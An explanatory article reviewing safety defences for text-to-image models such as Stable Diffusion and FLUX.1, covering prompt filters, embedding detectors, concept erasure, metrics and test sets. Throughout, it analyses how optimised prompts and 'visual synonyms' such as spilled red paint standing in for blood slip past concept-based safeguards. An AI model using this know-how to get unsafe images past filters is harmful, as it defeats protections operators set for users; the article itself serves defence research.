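# Why text-to-image safety defences are built around named unsafe concepts, and what they miss

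## How text-to-image models work and where safeguards act

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a new picture. Well-known examples are OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen, Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1. Anyone can download the trained weights of the last two. Developers train such models on captioned pictures from the web, which include pornography and gore. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) reports that the English training set behind the first Stable Diffusion models had over 2.32 billion image-text pairs, and that the developers chose not to remove the material already marked as inappropriate. The developers say on the model card for *stable diffusion v1 1* that the model is unfit for product use without additional safety mechanisms.

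A model with that training can draw nudity, bloody violence and other kinds of content that its operator wants to prevent. Each kind is called an unsafe concept. Researchers have built many safeguards against unsafe concepts, and most require someone to specify the concept with a word, an example prompt or an example picture. Whether this leaves the safeguards weak against harm that nobody specified depends a good deal on the steps between the prompt and the picture.

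### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, uses a chain of separate parts to turn a harmless prompt like "a red apple on a wooden table" into an image. Its published files, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, have separate folders for the text encoder, the denoising network (a U-Net), the image autoencoder and a safety checker.

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or word fragments. The text encoder then turns the tokens into a list of vectors, called embeddings. Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes its text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The rest of the image-generation process uses only the embeddings.

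The picture begins as random noise in a compressed space. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced this design to save computing power. Their autoencoder squeezes a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and can unpack the latent again with little visible loss. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion's latent measures 64 by 64. To train the denoiser, researchers take the latent of a real captioned picture, add a known noise $\epsilon$, and adjust the network's weights $\theta$ until its guess at the noise comes close:

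$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $t$ is the noise level and $c$ is the embedded caption.

To generate an image, the program starts with a latent of pure noise. It has the network predict the noise in the latent, removes part of that predicted noise, and repeats. *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares sixteen existing defences with a new one, uses 50 such steps. The broad composition settles early and the fine detail late. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into the finished image.

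### How the words reach the image

The prompt gets into the picture through cross-attention, a type of layer that recurs throughout the U-Net. Each layer computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

with $Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t)$, $K = W_K\,\tau(y)$ and $V = W_V\,\tau(y)$. The term $\varphi(z_t)$ stands for the half-formed image inside the network, $\tau(y)$ for the embeddings of the prompt $y$, $d$ for the length of the vectors, and the three $W$ matrices for weights that the network has learned. Every location in the image yields a query, and every token yields a key and a value. The match between a query and a key sets how much of that token's value flows into that location.

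Suppose the scaled scores at a spot where the apple is forming are 2 for "red", 2 for "apple" and 0 for "table", ignoring the other tokens. The softmax turns these into weights that add up to one: 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The spot takes in a blend of values that is almost entirely "red" and "apple". The weights for each word can be drawn as a map over the picture. In an *A-STAR* (2023) example with a cat and a bird, the weight for each word falls on the region where that animal appears.

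The keys and values in this calculation come only from the text, so every word affects the image through $W_K$ and $W_V$, and those matrices are a common target for concept editing. Each layer runs the calculation several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, and adds up the results, so a researcher can measure or silence one head without changing the others.

Cross-attention by itself tends to give pictures that follow the prompt too loosely. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans proposed what became the usual remedy in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training they blank out the caption at random, so that one network learns to denoise both with a caption and without one. At each step of generation the network then makes two predictions, one for the prompt $c$ and one for an empty caption $\varnothing$, and the program combines them:

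$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

The number $s$ is the guidance scale. Suppose that for one entry of the latent, the network predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At $s=0$ the result is 0.20, so the prompt has no effect. At $s=1$ it is 0.30. At $s=7.5$, the setting that Huang and colleagues use, it is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, which exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. The defence of Schramowski and colleagues uses the same arithmetic to push the image away from unsafe concepts, with a third prediction for a text that names them.

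### Newer models, and why the old one persists

Black Forest Labs describes its model FLUX.1, which has no U-Net, as a rectified flow transformer (*FLUX.1 Kontext*, 2025). In rectified flow training, the network learns a velocity $v$, with $dZ_t = v(Z_t,t)\,dt$, that carries the latent along a straight path from noise to picture. According to *Flux-Guard* (2026), the straight path lets the model produce good pictures in fewer steps than the older kind of diffusion needs.

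The transformer part affects safeguards more. In Stable Diffusion's cross-attention, the image supplies the queries and the text supplies the keys and values. In FLUX.1, text and image each supply queries, keys and values, and the model runs attention over a single sequence of text tokens and image tokens. *ReFlex* (2025) describes 19 blocks with separate weights for text and image, followed by 38 blocks in which the two share weights. *SHIFT* (2026) describes a second route for the prompt, in which a single pooled embedding of the whole prompt is combined with the timestep and adjusts the computation inside the blocks.

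Much of FLUX.1 has no exact counterpart to the text-only matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ that some defences rewrite in Stable Diffusion. Kim and Qi (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that methods fitted to one denoiser need changes or a redesign for another. A retrained CLIP text encoder transfers more easily, but only to models that still depend on CLIP.

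Much safety research still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Huang and colleagues say little to justify this choice beyond calling the model "prevalent" and noting that recent work used it. A better reason is that many earlier defences exist as code for this family of models, so a broad comparison has to use it. On FLUX.1, Huang and colleagues compare their method with only four others. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also gives a defence more to suppress, because its developers did not filter sexual material out of the training data, whereas the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did. Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 are evidence about one architecture and one text encoder, so whether they carry over to current systems has to be tested each time.

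### Where a safeguard can act

A defender can step in at six places along this route.

| Place | What a safeguard can do there | What it has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Remove unsafe pictures before training | Pictures and captions |
| Prompt | Refuse or rewrite the request | Words |
| Embedding | Detect unsafe vectors, or shift them towards harmless ones | The encoded prompt |
| Model weights | Edit or prune the model so that it no longer draws a concept | Examples of the concept, before any user arrives |
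| Internal activations | Steer the denoising steps while the image forms | The encoded prompt and the half-formed image |
| Finished image | Withhold a picture that a classifier judges unsafe | Pixels |

A check on the prompt runs before the image exists, so it may miss harmless words that lead to an unsafe image. A check on the finished image can catch unsafe content whatever the wording, provided that its classifier recognises the content. Changes to the weights are made before anyone types a prompt, so they cover only what the defender thought to include. They also assume that concepts occupy at least partly separate places in the model's representations, as Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) point out in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*. Where two concepts share a place, removing one damages the other.

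Stable Diffusion's safety checker runs after generation, and whoever runs the model can leave it out. When Schramowski and colleagues tried examples they knew the checker would withhold on the image site lexica.art, the site produced the images, apparently without restriction. One advantage of changing the model's weights instead is that the change is part of the model file.

### How researchers score a defence

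The main metric is the attack success rate, the share of pictures generated from $N$ test prompts that an automatic detector classifies as unsafe. A lower rate means a better defence. Kim and Qi call the same fraction the "erasure success rate", where, confusingly, lower is also better.

The results then depend on the detector. For nudity, most papers use NudeNet, a network that finds and labels body parts, so the results also depend on which labels count. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. Huang and colleagues count any of nine labels, including bellies, feet and armpits, detected with a confidence above 0.5. In their breakdown, bellies, feet or armpits made up 130 of 252 detections for unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one test set. For one defence, AdvUnlearn, on another test set, 77 of 79 detections were armpits. One picture can contain several detections, so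 the rates can't be corrected exactly from the published counts, but AdvUnlearn's 8% "success rate" for attackers on that set is very unlikely to mean that 8% of the pictures were nude. Nudity rates from papers that count different labels are not comparable.

Other unsafe concepts need other detectors. Schramowski and colleagues combined NudeNet with Q16, a broad classifier of inappropriate images, and reported that Q16 tends to flag harmless images. Its false-positive rate was roughly the same as the overall share of images flagged at their strongest safety setting, 9%. Once a defence reaches 9%, this test may therefore be unable to detect further improvement. For violence, Huang and colleagues use a CLIP-based classifier that scores each image from 0 to 1, and they flag anything above 0.5.

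A low attack success rate means little on its own, because a broken model also scores well. When Huang and colleagues applied their intervention to randomly chosen attention heads, the attack success rate fell to between 0 and 1% on every test set, and the pictures fell apart. Papers therefore add two measures of what survives. The CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's embedding of a picture and CLIP's embedding of its prompt, usually multiplied by 100, and higher is better. In that experiment it dropped from about 31 to 22 for nudity and 19 for violence. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real photographs. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a vector, and the formula measures how far apart the two clouds of vectors lie, using their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$:

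$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated, and a lower FID is better. With the random heads, FID rose from about 69 to 260 for nudity and 549 for violence.

FID values are hard to compare across papers. Schramowski and colleagues report 14.43 for unprotected Stable Diffusion, while Huang and colleagues report 68.58. Much of the gap probably comes from sample size, because small samples inflate FID, and the first figure used 30,000 pictures while the second used 1,000 prompts. FID also doesn't track people's preferences very well. In Schramowski and colleagues' tests, it worsened to 18.76 at the strongest safety setting, yet about 64% of user judgements rated the safer picture as good as the original or better. Both measures are also usually calculated on COCO, a collection of captions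 for everyday scenes, so a defence could ruin every picture of ketchup, because ketchup looks like blood, and hardly change either score.

### The test prompts

Four sets of prompts recur in the evidence. I2P ("inappropriate image prompts") contains 4,703 prompts that real users wrote for Stable Diffusion, across seven categories from hate to illegal activity. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion contain optimised prompts, which are produced by automated search. Ring-A-Bell covers nudity and violence, while MMA-Diffusion's official benchmark covers only nudity. The visual synonym set of Huang and colleagues contains readable sentences that use harmless words but produce pictures that look like nudity or violence. It has only 89 prompts for nudity and 121 for violence, so a single picture changes the nudity rate by more than one percentage point.

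I2P is best read as a mixture of direct and indirect requests, although Huang and colleagues label it "explicit" and treat it as the test of openly unsafe requests. In the original paper, Schramowski and colleagues scored the wording of every prompt with Perspective API, a service that rates text for toxicity, and found that "a mere 1.5%", or about 70 prompts, were toxic. The link between toxic wording and unsafe pictures was weak. Toxicity is a narrow test, since a calm request for a nude portrait names an unsafe concept without being toxic, so the share of prompts that name one must be higher than 1.5%. The subset in *AEGIS* is filtered by how often a prompt leads to inappropriate pictures, not by its wording. A defence that does well on I2P has therefore shown more than an ability to block listed words.

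The unprotected models give a baseline. These are the shares of pictures that NudeNet flagged for nudity in the tests of Huang and colleagues, bellies and armpits included:

| Test set | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 45% | 33% | 37% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 73% | 31% | 39% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 94% | 82% | 86% |
| Visual synonyms | 98% | 54% | 85% |

FLUX.1, the newest of the three models, does worse than Stable Diffusion 2.1 on every row, so the newer architecture has not removed the problem. The gap between test sets is wider for violence, where I2P prompts led to flagged pictures 12 to 13% of the time on all three models and visual synonyms did so 51 to 65% of the time. The detector may account for part of that gap, because a classifier that mistakes a faithful picture of a harmless red liquid for blood would raise the rate for visual synonyms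 and leave the I2P rate largely unchanged.

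## What it means for an unsafe concept to be exposed

Whether a picture of a red liquid counts as "blood" depends on how "concept" is defined. Papers on safe image generation use "concept" to mean a word, an embedding (or a direction among embeddings), a set of images, or a rule in a content policy. A defence can succeed completely under one of these definitions and fail under another.

### Four meanings of "concept"

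The simplest approach treats the concept as a word. *TRACE* (2025), a paper on erasing concepts, writes $w$ for the target token and says that a model knows the concept if adding $w$ to a prompt significantly changes the pictures. After erasure, a prompt with $w$ should give the pictures that the original model gives when a neutral word replaces $w$. A prompt without $w$ or its synonyms should give much the same pictures as before. If the target is "blood", a prompt for spilled red paint contains neither the word nor a synonym, so a model that meets the definition must still produce much the same pictures for it, even if they look like blood.

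Other methods work with the text encoder's vectors. *CE-SDWV* (2025) stacks the embeddings of tokens related to the target in a matrix and treats the matrix's largest components as the concept. This covers more than one word, but distances between embeddings don't always match differences in meaning. *CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko and colleagues, 2025) found that "dog" is closer to "cat" in CLIP's space (a distance of 0.419) than to "guide dog" (0.539), so a defence that removed everything within 0.45 of "dog" would remove "cat" but keep "guide dog".

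Editing a model can further separate the word for a concept from the embeddings that produce it. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested negative prompts, which name what a picture should avoid, on models that had already unlearned a concept. The prompts often helped little and sometimes made the defence worse. Embeddings found by concept inversion, a search for a vector that makes a model draw the concept, worked better in place of these prompts. This is probably because the edited model no longer connects the word with everything it can still draw of the concept.

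A defender can also specify a concept with pictures. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define nudity with 109 pairs of images, each showing the same person and scene before and after an image editor adds clothes. They train the model to steer towards the clothed version, whether it is given the original prompt or an empty one. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) combines prompts with pictures of the concept. A concept specified with pictures is whatever the pictures have in common, which may be more or less than the defender intended.

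Operators write rules. The default policy of *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), an image classifier from Google, prohibits "shocking, sensational, or gratuitous violence", such as "excessive blood and gore". A picture of a grazed knee shows blood but doesn't break that rule. Rules also vary between operators. For *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), Piao, Yan and colleagues had people label the same 62 pairs of images under five policies. The share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. The researchers deliberately made these two policies counterintuitive, so the range probably overstates how much real platforms differ.

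An example from Huang and colleagues shows how the four meanings differ. Their explicit prompt is "blood", their indirect prompt asks for spilled dark red paint, and their harmless counterpart is ketchup.

| Concept taken as | Blood | Spilled red paint that looks like blood | Ketchup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Embedding | Inside | Outside, if the prompt fits the formal definition below | Someone has to measure it |
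| Set of images | Inside | Probably inside | Possibly inside |
| Policy rule | Inside only if excessive or gratuitous | Depends on what the scene shows | Outside |

### Exposed concepts

An unsafe concept is exposed when someone gives it to a defence, by name, example prompt or example image, while building or running that defence. The term comes from Huang and colleagues, who write that existing defences are "largely organized around unsafe concepts explicitly exposed during filtering, editing, or localization". Elsewhere they write "explicitly named", which is a stronger claim because a concept specified by pictures is exposed but needs no name. SafeGen, one of the defences in their comparison, learned from pairs of censored and uncensored images. *Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes SafeGen's method as independent of text.

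Exposure also comes in degrees. Qiu and colleagues propose a defence, Embedding Sanitizer, that learns to shift embeddings from unsafe words towards safe ones. In their experiments, it receives one pair of words for each of seven categories, such as "violent" and "peaceful". All seven categories are exposed, but the pair for illegal activity is "illegal" and "legal", so a single adjective has to cover everything from drug dealing to forged documents.

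### How harm escapes exposure

An indirect description leads to a listed unsafe concept without naming it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EIUP*, call such texts "implicit unsafe prompts". Their harmless parallel is a request for a painting of a starry night, which will probably produce van Gogh's style without mentioning him. Some indirect descriptions mean the same thing as the name they replace. Xue and colleagues give the example of "the first mouse character by Walt Disney" for Mickey Mouse. A visual synonym has a different meaning but describes something that looks similar. Nudity is a hard case because there may be no single word to leave out. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) suggests that nudity is more abstract than an object or a style, since it often emerges from cues such as posture and the amount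 of bare skin.

An unlisted harm belongs to a category that the defence was never given, so a user can get it with a plain request. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark, sorts risky prompts into 6 main categories and 14 subcategories, while Huang and colleagues test two concepts. In a comparison by Piao and colleagues across nine categories of harm, Stable Diffusion's own image filter and NudeNet have scores only for sexual content. To test a defence against unlisted harms, researchers have to withhold a category from it and then test on that category. *PromptSafe* (2025) leaves five categories out of its training but includes them in its tests: self-harm, shocking content, hate, illegal activity and harassment.

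Combined harm comes from putting together concepts that are each permitted. A politician and a prison cell are both permitted subjects, but a realistic picture of the politician in the cell can pass for news of an arrest. To list the harmful combinations, a defender with 1,000 permitted concepts would have to consider 499,500 pairs, nearly all of them harmless.

Huang and colleagues tested visual synonyms that lead to nudity and bloody violence, which the defences they compared already target. Their results therefore concern indirect descriptions and can't establish how the same defences handle unlisted or combined harm.

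Optimised prompts, like visual synonyms, can avoid listed words, but they tend to be garbled text whose embedding still carries the unsafe concept. A defence that inspects embeddings may therefore detect them. A visual synonym keeps the look of the unsafe concept without carrying the concept in its embedding, so a defence's success against optimised prompts is weak evidence that it works against visual synonyms.

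### Visual synonyms, formally

Huang and colleagues define a visual synonym relative to two other prompts. One is explicit, $c_{\text{exp}}$, for example "a bloody crime". The other is a harmless control, $c_{\text{ben}}$, for example "spilled blue paint". The candidate, $c_{\text{syn}}$, is "spilled red paint". Writing $E(c)$ for the text encoder's embedding of a prompt, they require

$$\cos\bigl(E(c_{\text{syn}}),E(c_{\text{ben}})\bigr)-\cos\bigl(E(c_{\text{syn}}),E(c_{\text{exp}})\bigr)\ \ge\ \delta,\qquad \delta>0$$

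Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The candidate's similarity to the control must exceed its similarity to the explicit prompt by at least $\delta$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that red paint has a similarity of 0.90 to blue paint and 0.55 to the bloody crime. The difference is 0.35, so the prompt qualifies for any $\delta$ up to that value.

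The second condition is that the finished picture must move away from the picture that the control produces and towards pictures of the unsafe concept. This condition is stated in words, with no measure of distance and no threshold.

The formula sets a looser condition than the surrounding text, which describes visual synonyms as "semantically orthogonal" to prohibited concepts. Orthogonal vectors have a similarity of 0, but a prompt with a similarity of 0.55 passes. The result also depends on the choice of control. The control "spilled blue paint" shares two of its three words with the candidate, so the two are likely to have a high similarity. If the control were "ketchup", with a similarity of, say, 0.60, the margin would shrink to 0.05 and the same prompt might no longer count as a visual synonym.

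A more serious problem is that an honest request for red paint can meet both conditions. A faithful picture of red paint on a floor differs from one of blue paint and looks more like blood. The definition therefore identifies resemblance, and someone still has to apply a policy to decide whether the picture is harmful.

### The argument and its authors

The case that Huang and colleagues make against existing defences rests on four premises:

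1. Defences take their target from exposed concepts.
2. A user can reach the same harm without them.
3. What a defence learns from the exposed form does not carry over.
4. Widening the target harms innocent images.

If all four hold, a defence must either let visual synonyms through or spoil pictures of things like ketchup. The paper presents its own defence, AEGIS, as the way to avoid this choice, so the team behind it has a stake in the argument. The team also chose the tests. The paper's wording is often cautious: text-based defences "may fail", and visual synonyms "can bypass" others.

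Researchers in this field tend to criticise existing defences for the weakness their own method addresses. Qiu and colleagues argued in 2024 that existing methods work on the image side and neglect the text, and they proposed cleaning text embeddings. Two of them, Mi Zhang and Min Yang, also co-wrote the AEGIS paper, which argues that many defences rely too heavily on explicit text and proposes a remedy inside the image network. Both criticisms may be fair, since they can apply to different methods, but neither comes from a neutral survey.

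### Premise 1: defences take their target from exposed concepts

Several other teams describe the field the same way, though they too are promoting rival methods. *ACE* (2025) says ESD, an early erasure method, unlearns a concept "given only the concept's name and no additional data". According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), such methods remain tied to the specific prompts used during erasure. Xiang and colleagues argue that even methods that train against adversarial prompts build their robustness around prompts or embeddings associated with the erased concept.

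The premise would be false if a defence worked without anyone telling it, at any stage, what to prevent. AEGIS does not refute it, because its developers give it the phrase "A photo of a bloody violent scene" to represent violence and use 60 visual synonym prompts per concept to decide where in the network to intervene. Visual synonyms are therefore also exposed for AEGIS.

Any defender has to indicate somehow what counts as unsafe, so exposure alone can't explain why one defence fails where another succeeds. The form and timing of the exposure might explain it. The classifier that Piao and colleagues propose takes a written policy as input each time it classifies an image. An operator can therefore add a category by writing a few sentences, without retraining the classifier, though the new category is still an exposed concept.

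### Premise 2: a user can reach the same harm without naming it

The high rates of flagged pictures from visual synonyms on unprotected models support this premise. The premise would be false if people applying a stated policy judged most of those pictures acceptable. Some may be acceptable, because the detectors are crude. Xiang and colleagues observed that NudeNet frequently flags censored or non-explicit pictures, and replaced it with a model that judges whether recognisable explicit nudity is present. The prompts are also not always as innocent as the paint example suggests. One violence prompt that Huang and colleagues use to illustrate their results mentions an injured person, so a careful reader could guess what the picture would show.

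The most direct objection comes from Qiu and colleagues, who argue that unsafe pictures often originate in unsafe descriptions because a text-to-image model exists to match its text. A request for a cute dog, they argue, is extremely unlikely to produce nudity. But that prompt has nothing to do with nudity, whereas an attacker picks a visual synonym because it resembles the unsafe concept. The premise holds as long as someone looking for exceptions can find them, even though most unsafe pictures may well come from unsafe wording.

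### Premise 3: what a defence learns does not carry over

The argument depends mostly on this premise. It would be wrong if a defence given only the named form of a concept blocked indirect descriptions about as well as direct requests. There is some early evidence of this. *Receler* (2023) shows that an erased model can avoid generating a target, such as an aeroplane, when given paraphrases that never mention it, although the paper supports this only with sample pictures. Qiu and colleagues give a reason to expect such results, which is that synonyms like "nude" and "naked" usually lie close together in embedding space, so training on one can also affect the other.

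That reasoning works for words with similar meanings but not for visual synonyms, which are defined as having embeddings nearer to a harmless control than to the unsafe concept. Xue and colleagues measured distances showing that, even among ordinary words, near neighbours in the embedding space can be the wrong ones.

A stronger objection is that a named concept may still match an image whose prompt never names it. Chen and colleagues give the model a second prompt containing the word "nude" while it generates an image from the user's prompt. Cross-attention then shows where the partly generated image matches that word. In their example, the word matches the naked region even though the user never wrote it. AEGIS relies on a similar match. Its anchor is an explicit phrase, so the defence can work only if a visual synonym's activations come to resemble those of the phrase.

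What a defence learns about the text, or about the parts of the network that explicit prompts activate most strongly, might not apply to a harmless-sounding prompt. The premise can't mean that nothing carries over, because the paper's own defence would then fail. Whether what a defence learns does carry over has to be tested for each defence.

### Premise 4: widening the target harms innocent images

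Blood, red paint and ketchup share a colour and a texture, so a defence that catches the paint by suppressing those features will also damage the ketchup. To refute this premise, a study would have to widen a defence's target and show that the model can still generate a large and varied set of harmless lookalikes correctly, preferably with people as judges. Huang and colleagues tested only five harmless lookalike prompts per concept and used an automatic score, which is too little evidence to establish a general rule either way.

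A defender might also erase expressions related to the target concept while protecting neighbouring concepts. For each target, Xue and colleagues use a language model to generate 15 related expressions to erase and 15 neighbouring concepts to keep. They train on a selection from both lists, giving more weight to entries generated with higher confidence. In their tests on objects, this did little damage to neighbours held back from training, whose accuracy score was 79.6%, against 80.6% in the unedited model. Erasure of related expressions held back from training was incomplete, with their score falling from 91.6% to 26.3% (lower is better).

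Their targets were things like dogs, and a language model can easily list breeds of dog to erase and other animals to keep. A list for blood is harder to write because it would have to cover anything that might look like blood in a picture. Huang and colleagues consider such a list impractical because an attacker can always come up with another description.

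## Filtering prompts, embeddings, images and training data

The simplest list of this kind is a blocklist of words. A program searches each prompt for words the operator has forbidden and rejects any match before the model generates an image. The operator defines the unsafe concept as a string of letters, and the filter uses no other information. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) reported in *Latent Guard* that the commercial image generator Midjourney blocked prompts containing specific words and that a rival, Leonardo.ai, appeared to do the same. Companies disclose little about these lists, so outsiders usually have to build their own to test how well the approach works.

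Liu and colleagues did this with 723 harmful concepts and about 226,000 prompts. A language model wrote prompts that name each concept, then rewrote each prompt without the harmful part, changing "a man gets murdered" to "a man gets kissed", for example. The team also made two harder versions of the unsafe prompts, one replacing the concept's name with a synonym and the other replacing it with optimised text. About half of the prompts in each test are harmless, so a filter that lets everything through scores roughly 50%.

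The blocklist, which contained 145 concepts, sorted 89.5% of prompts correctly when the unsafe ones named the concept. When they used synonyms instead, it sorted 48.2% correctly, slightly worse than having no filter. It must have missed nearly all the synonyms and also blocked a few harmless prompts, which can easily happen when a program searches for strings of letters ("begun" contains "gun"). On a separate set of 578 concepts, the blocklist scored 54.9% with synonyms, partly because some of the synonyms were on the list.

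### Detectors that read embeddings

Latent Guard, Liu and colleagues' filter, still checks prompts against a list of unsafe concepts, but it compares meanings instead of spelling. It adds a small trained layer on top of the image model's text encoder, which stays unchanged. The layer takes a concept and a prompt and uses cross-attention to give more weight to the prompt words relevant to the concept. During training, it learns to place an unsafe prompt close to its concept and to push harmless prompts away.

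When the team trained Latent Guard without the harmless near-copies, its score for ranking unsafe prompts above harmless ones fell from 0.91 to 0.61 on synonyms, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

When a prompt arrives, Latent Guard compares it with every concept $c$ on the list and blocks it if

$$1-\cos(h_c,\,h_{p,c})<\gamma$$

for at least one of them. Here $h_c$ is the concept's embedding, $h_{p,c}$ is the embedding of the prompt as the trained layer computes it for that concept, and $\gamma$ is a threshold. The left-hand side is the cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way.

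An example with invented numbers shows how such a rule can go wrong. Suppose an embedding has only two entries, the first for injury and the second for everyday things. The listed concept "bloody violence" is (1, 0), and the threshold is 0.30.

| Prompt | Embedding | Cosine similarity | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bloody crime | (12, 5) | 0.92 | 0.08 | Blocked |
| A surgeon closing a wound | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.20 | Blocked |
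| Spilled dark red paint | (5, 12) | 0.38 | 0.62 | Allowed |

The filter blocks the prompt that names the concept, but it also blocks a harmless medical prompt and allows the paint prompt. If the operator wanted to block the paint prompt because its picture would look like the scene of a killing, the threshold would have to rise above 0.62, and the filter would still block the medical prompt. To allow the medical prompt, the operator would need a threshold of 0.20 or less. No single threshold gets all three prompts right, because the medical prompt is closer to the concept than the paint prompt is. A better embedding could change that order.

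The operator supplies the unsafe concepts to Latent Guard twice. The first time is in training, through 578 concepts and the prompts written for them. The second is at run time, through the list that the filter checks, which the operator can change without retraining. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues tested 145 concepts that were on the list but had played no part in training. These are the shares of prompts that each filter sorted correctly:

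| Filter | Concept named | Synonym | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word blocklist | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Distances in unmodified CLIP | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| Language model without a list | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

Latent Guard loses only about four percentage points when a synonym replaces the concept's name. This is evidence against a strong form of the third premise, that what a defence learns from the named form does not carry over. However, the synonyms in this test mean much the same as the words they replace, such as "brutalization" for physical abuse. The result supports carry-over between words with similar meanings, but the test doesn't include visual synonyms, such as red paint standing in for blood.

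Latent Guard's performance also depends heavily on which concepts the operator lists. Liu and colleagues shortened the list and tested the filter on two outside collections of prompts, Unsafe Diffusion and a mixture of I2P with harmless captions. On Unsafe Diffusion, accuracy fell from 79.4% with the full list to 60.0% with half of it and 54.8% with a tenth. On the I2P mixture, it fell from 70.1% to 62.9% and 56.1%. This is some of the most direct evidence that exposure matters, because the trained layer stayed the same and only the list changed. The team tuned the threshold separately for each collection, so an operator without labelled examples of users' prompts should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

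The language model in the table had no list of concepts. Liu and colleagues asked it whether each prompt was unsafe, and it did as well on synonyms as on named concepts. What it classed as unsafe depended on its training and the instruction, so someone had still told it what to look for, but in much broader terms. Its main drawback was the amount of computation it needed. It had 7 billion parameters and took 0.383 seconds per prompt, while Latent Guard took about a thousandth of a second to check 578 concepts. That matters less now that companies run much larger models on every request.

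*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) does not use an explicit list of concepts. CLIP's text encoder adds a marker to the end of every prompt, and the team found that the marker's embedding captures the meaning of the whole text. SafeGuider passes that embedding to a three-layer network that classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe. If the network classifies it as unsafe, a search procedure changes the prompt's tokens until the embedding looks safe, while staying as close as possible to the original meaning, so the user gets a harmless picture instead of a refusal. Like any trained classifier, the network learns what counts as unsafe from labelled examples. Qi and colleagues use seven categories: pornography, violence, hate speech, harassment, self-harm, shocking content and illegal activities.

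In their own tests, at most 5.48% of attacks succeeded, including attacks of kinds absent from training. Prompts that reword the request in natural language succeeded most often (1.34 to 5.48%). Prompts with optimised symbols succeeded less often (0.01 to 1.12%), which fits the team's finding that garbled prompts lie furthest from harmless ones in the embedding space, making them easier to tell apart from ordinary requests than readable prompts are.

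Huang and colleagues tested SafeGuider on visual synonyms, and the results only partly support their account of text-based defences. For nudity, the attack success rate was 7% on I2P but 37% on visual synonyms. For violence, SafeGuider reduced the rate on visual synonyms from 65% in the unprotected model to 11%. If the embeddings of these prompts carried no trace of violence, a filter that uses only the text should have had little effect. The likely explanation is that each visual synonym replaces a few words in a harmful prompt, and the rest of the sentence can still reveal the subject.

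### Projecting a prompt away from forbidden phrases

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) accepts every prompt but removes the part of its embedding that points towards a set of forbidden phrases. The operator supplies the phrases when the system runs, for example "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. Because SAFREE needs no training, each user could have a different list. Yoon and colleagues mention people with post-traumatic stress disorder, some of whom find pictures of skyscrapers or the deep sea distressing.

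The text encoder turns the $K$ phrases into vectors, which form the columns of a matrix $C$. Every mixture of those columns belongs to what the team calls the toxic subspace. The matrix

$$P_C = C\,(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top$$

picks out the part of any vector that lies inside the subspace, and $I-P_C$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, leaves the remainder.

SAFREE first looks for the words responsible. For each token $i$ it averages the embeddings of all the other tokens, giving $\bar p_{\setminus i}$, and measures the length of the remainder:

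$$d_{\setminus i} = (I-P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}$$

If the remainder is longer without a token, that token was pulling the prompt towards the subspace. SAFREE flags a token when this length exceeds the average for the other tokens by more than 1%. It then replaces the flagged embeddings with

$$p_{\text{proj}} = P_{\mathcal I}\,(I-P_C)\,p$$

where $P_{\mathcal I}$ projects the result back into the space spanned by the prompt's own averaged embeddings, so that the sentence stays coherent.

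In a simplified example without $P_{\mathcal I}$, the toxic subspace is the first of two coordinates. Projection changes a flagged token at (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 0.6), reducing its length from 1 to 0.6. A visual synonym at (0.1, 0.995) becomes (0, 0.995), almost the same vector, so the model would draw much the same picture. Projection can remove only what the embedding contains. Adding phrases enlarges the subspace and catches more, but projection also removes more of the meaning of harmless words.

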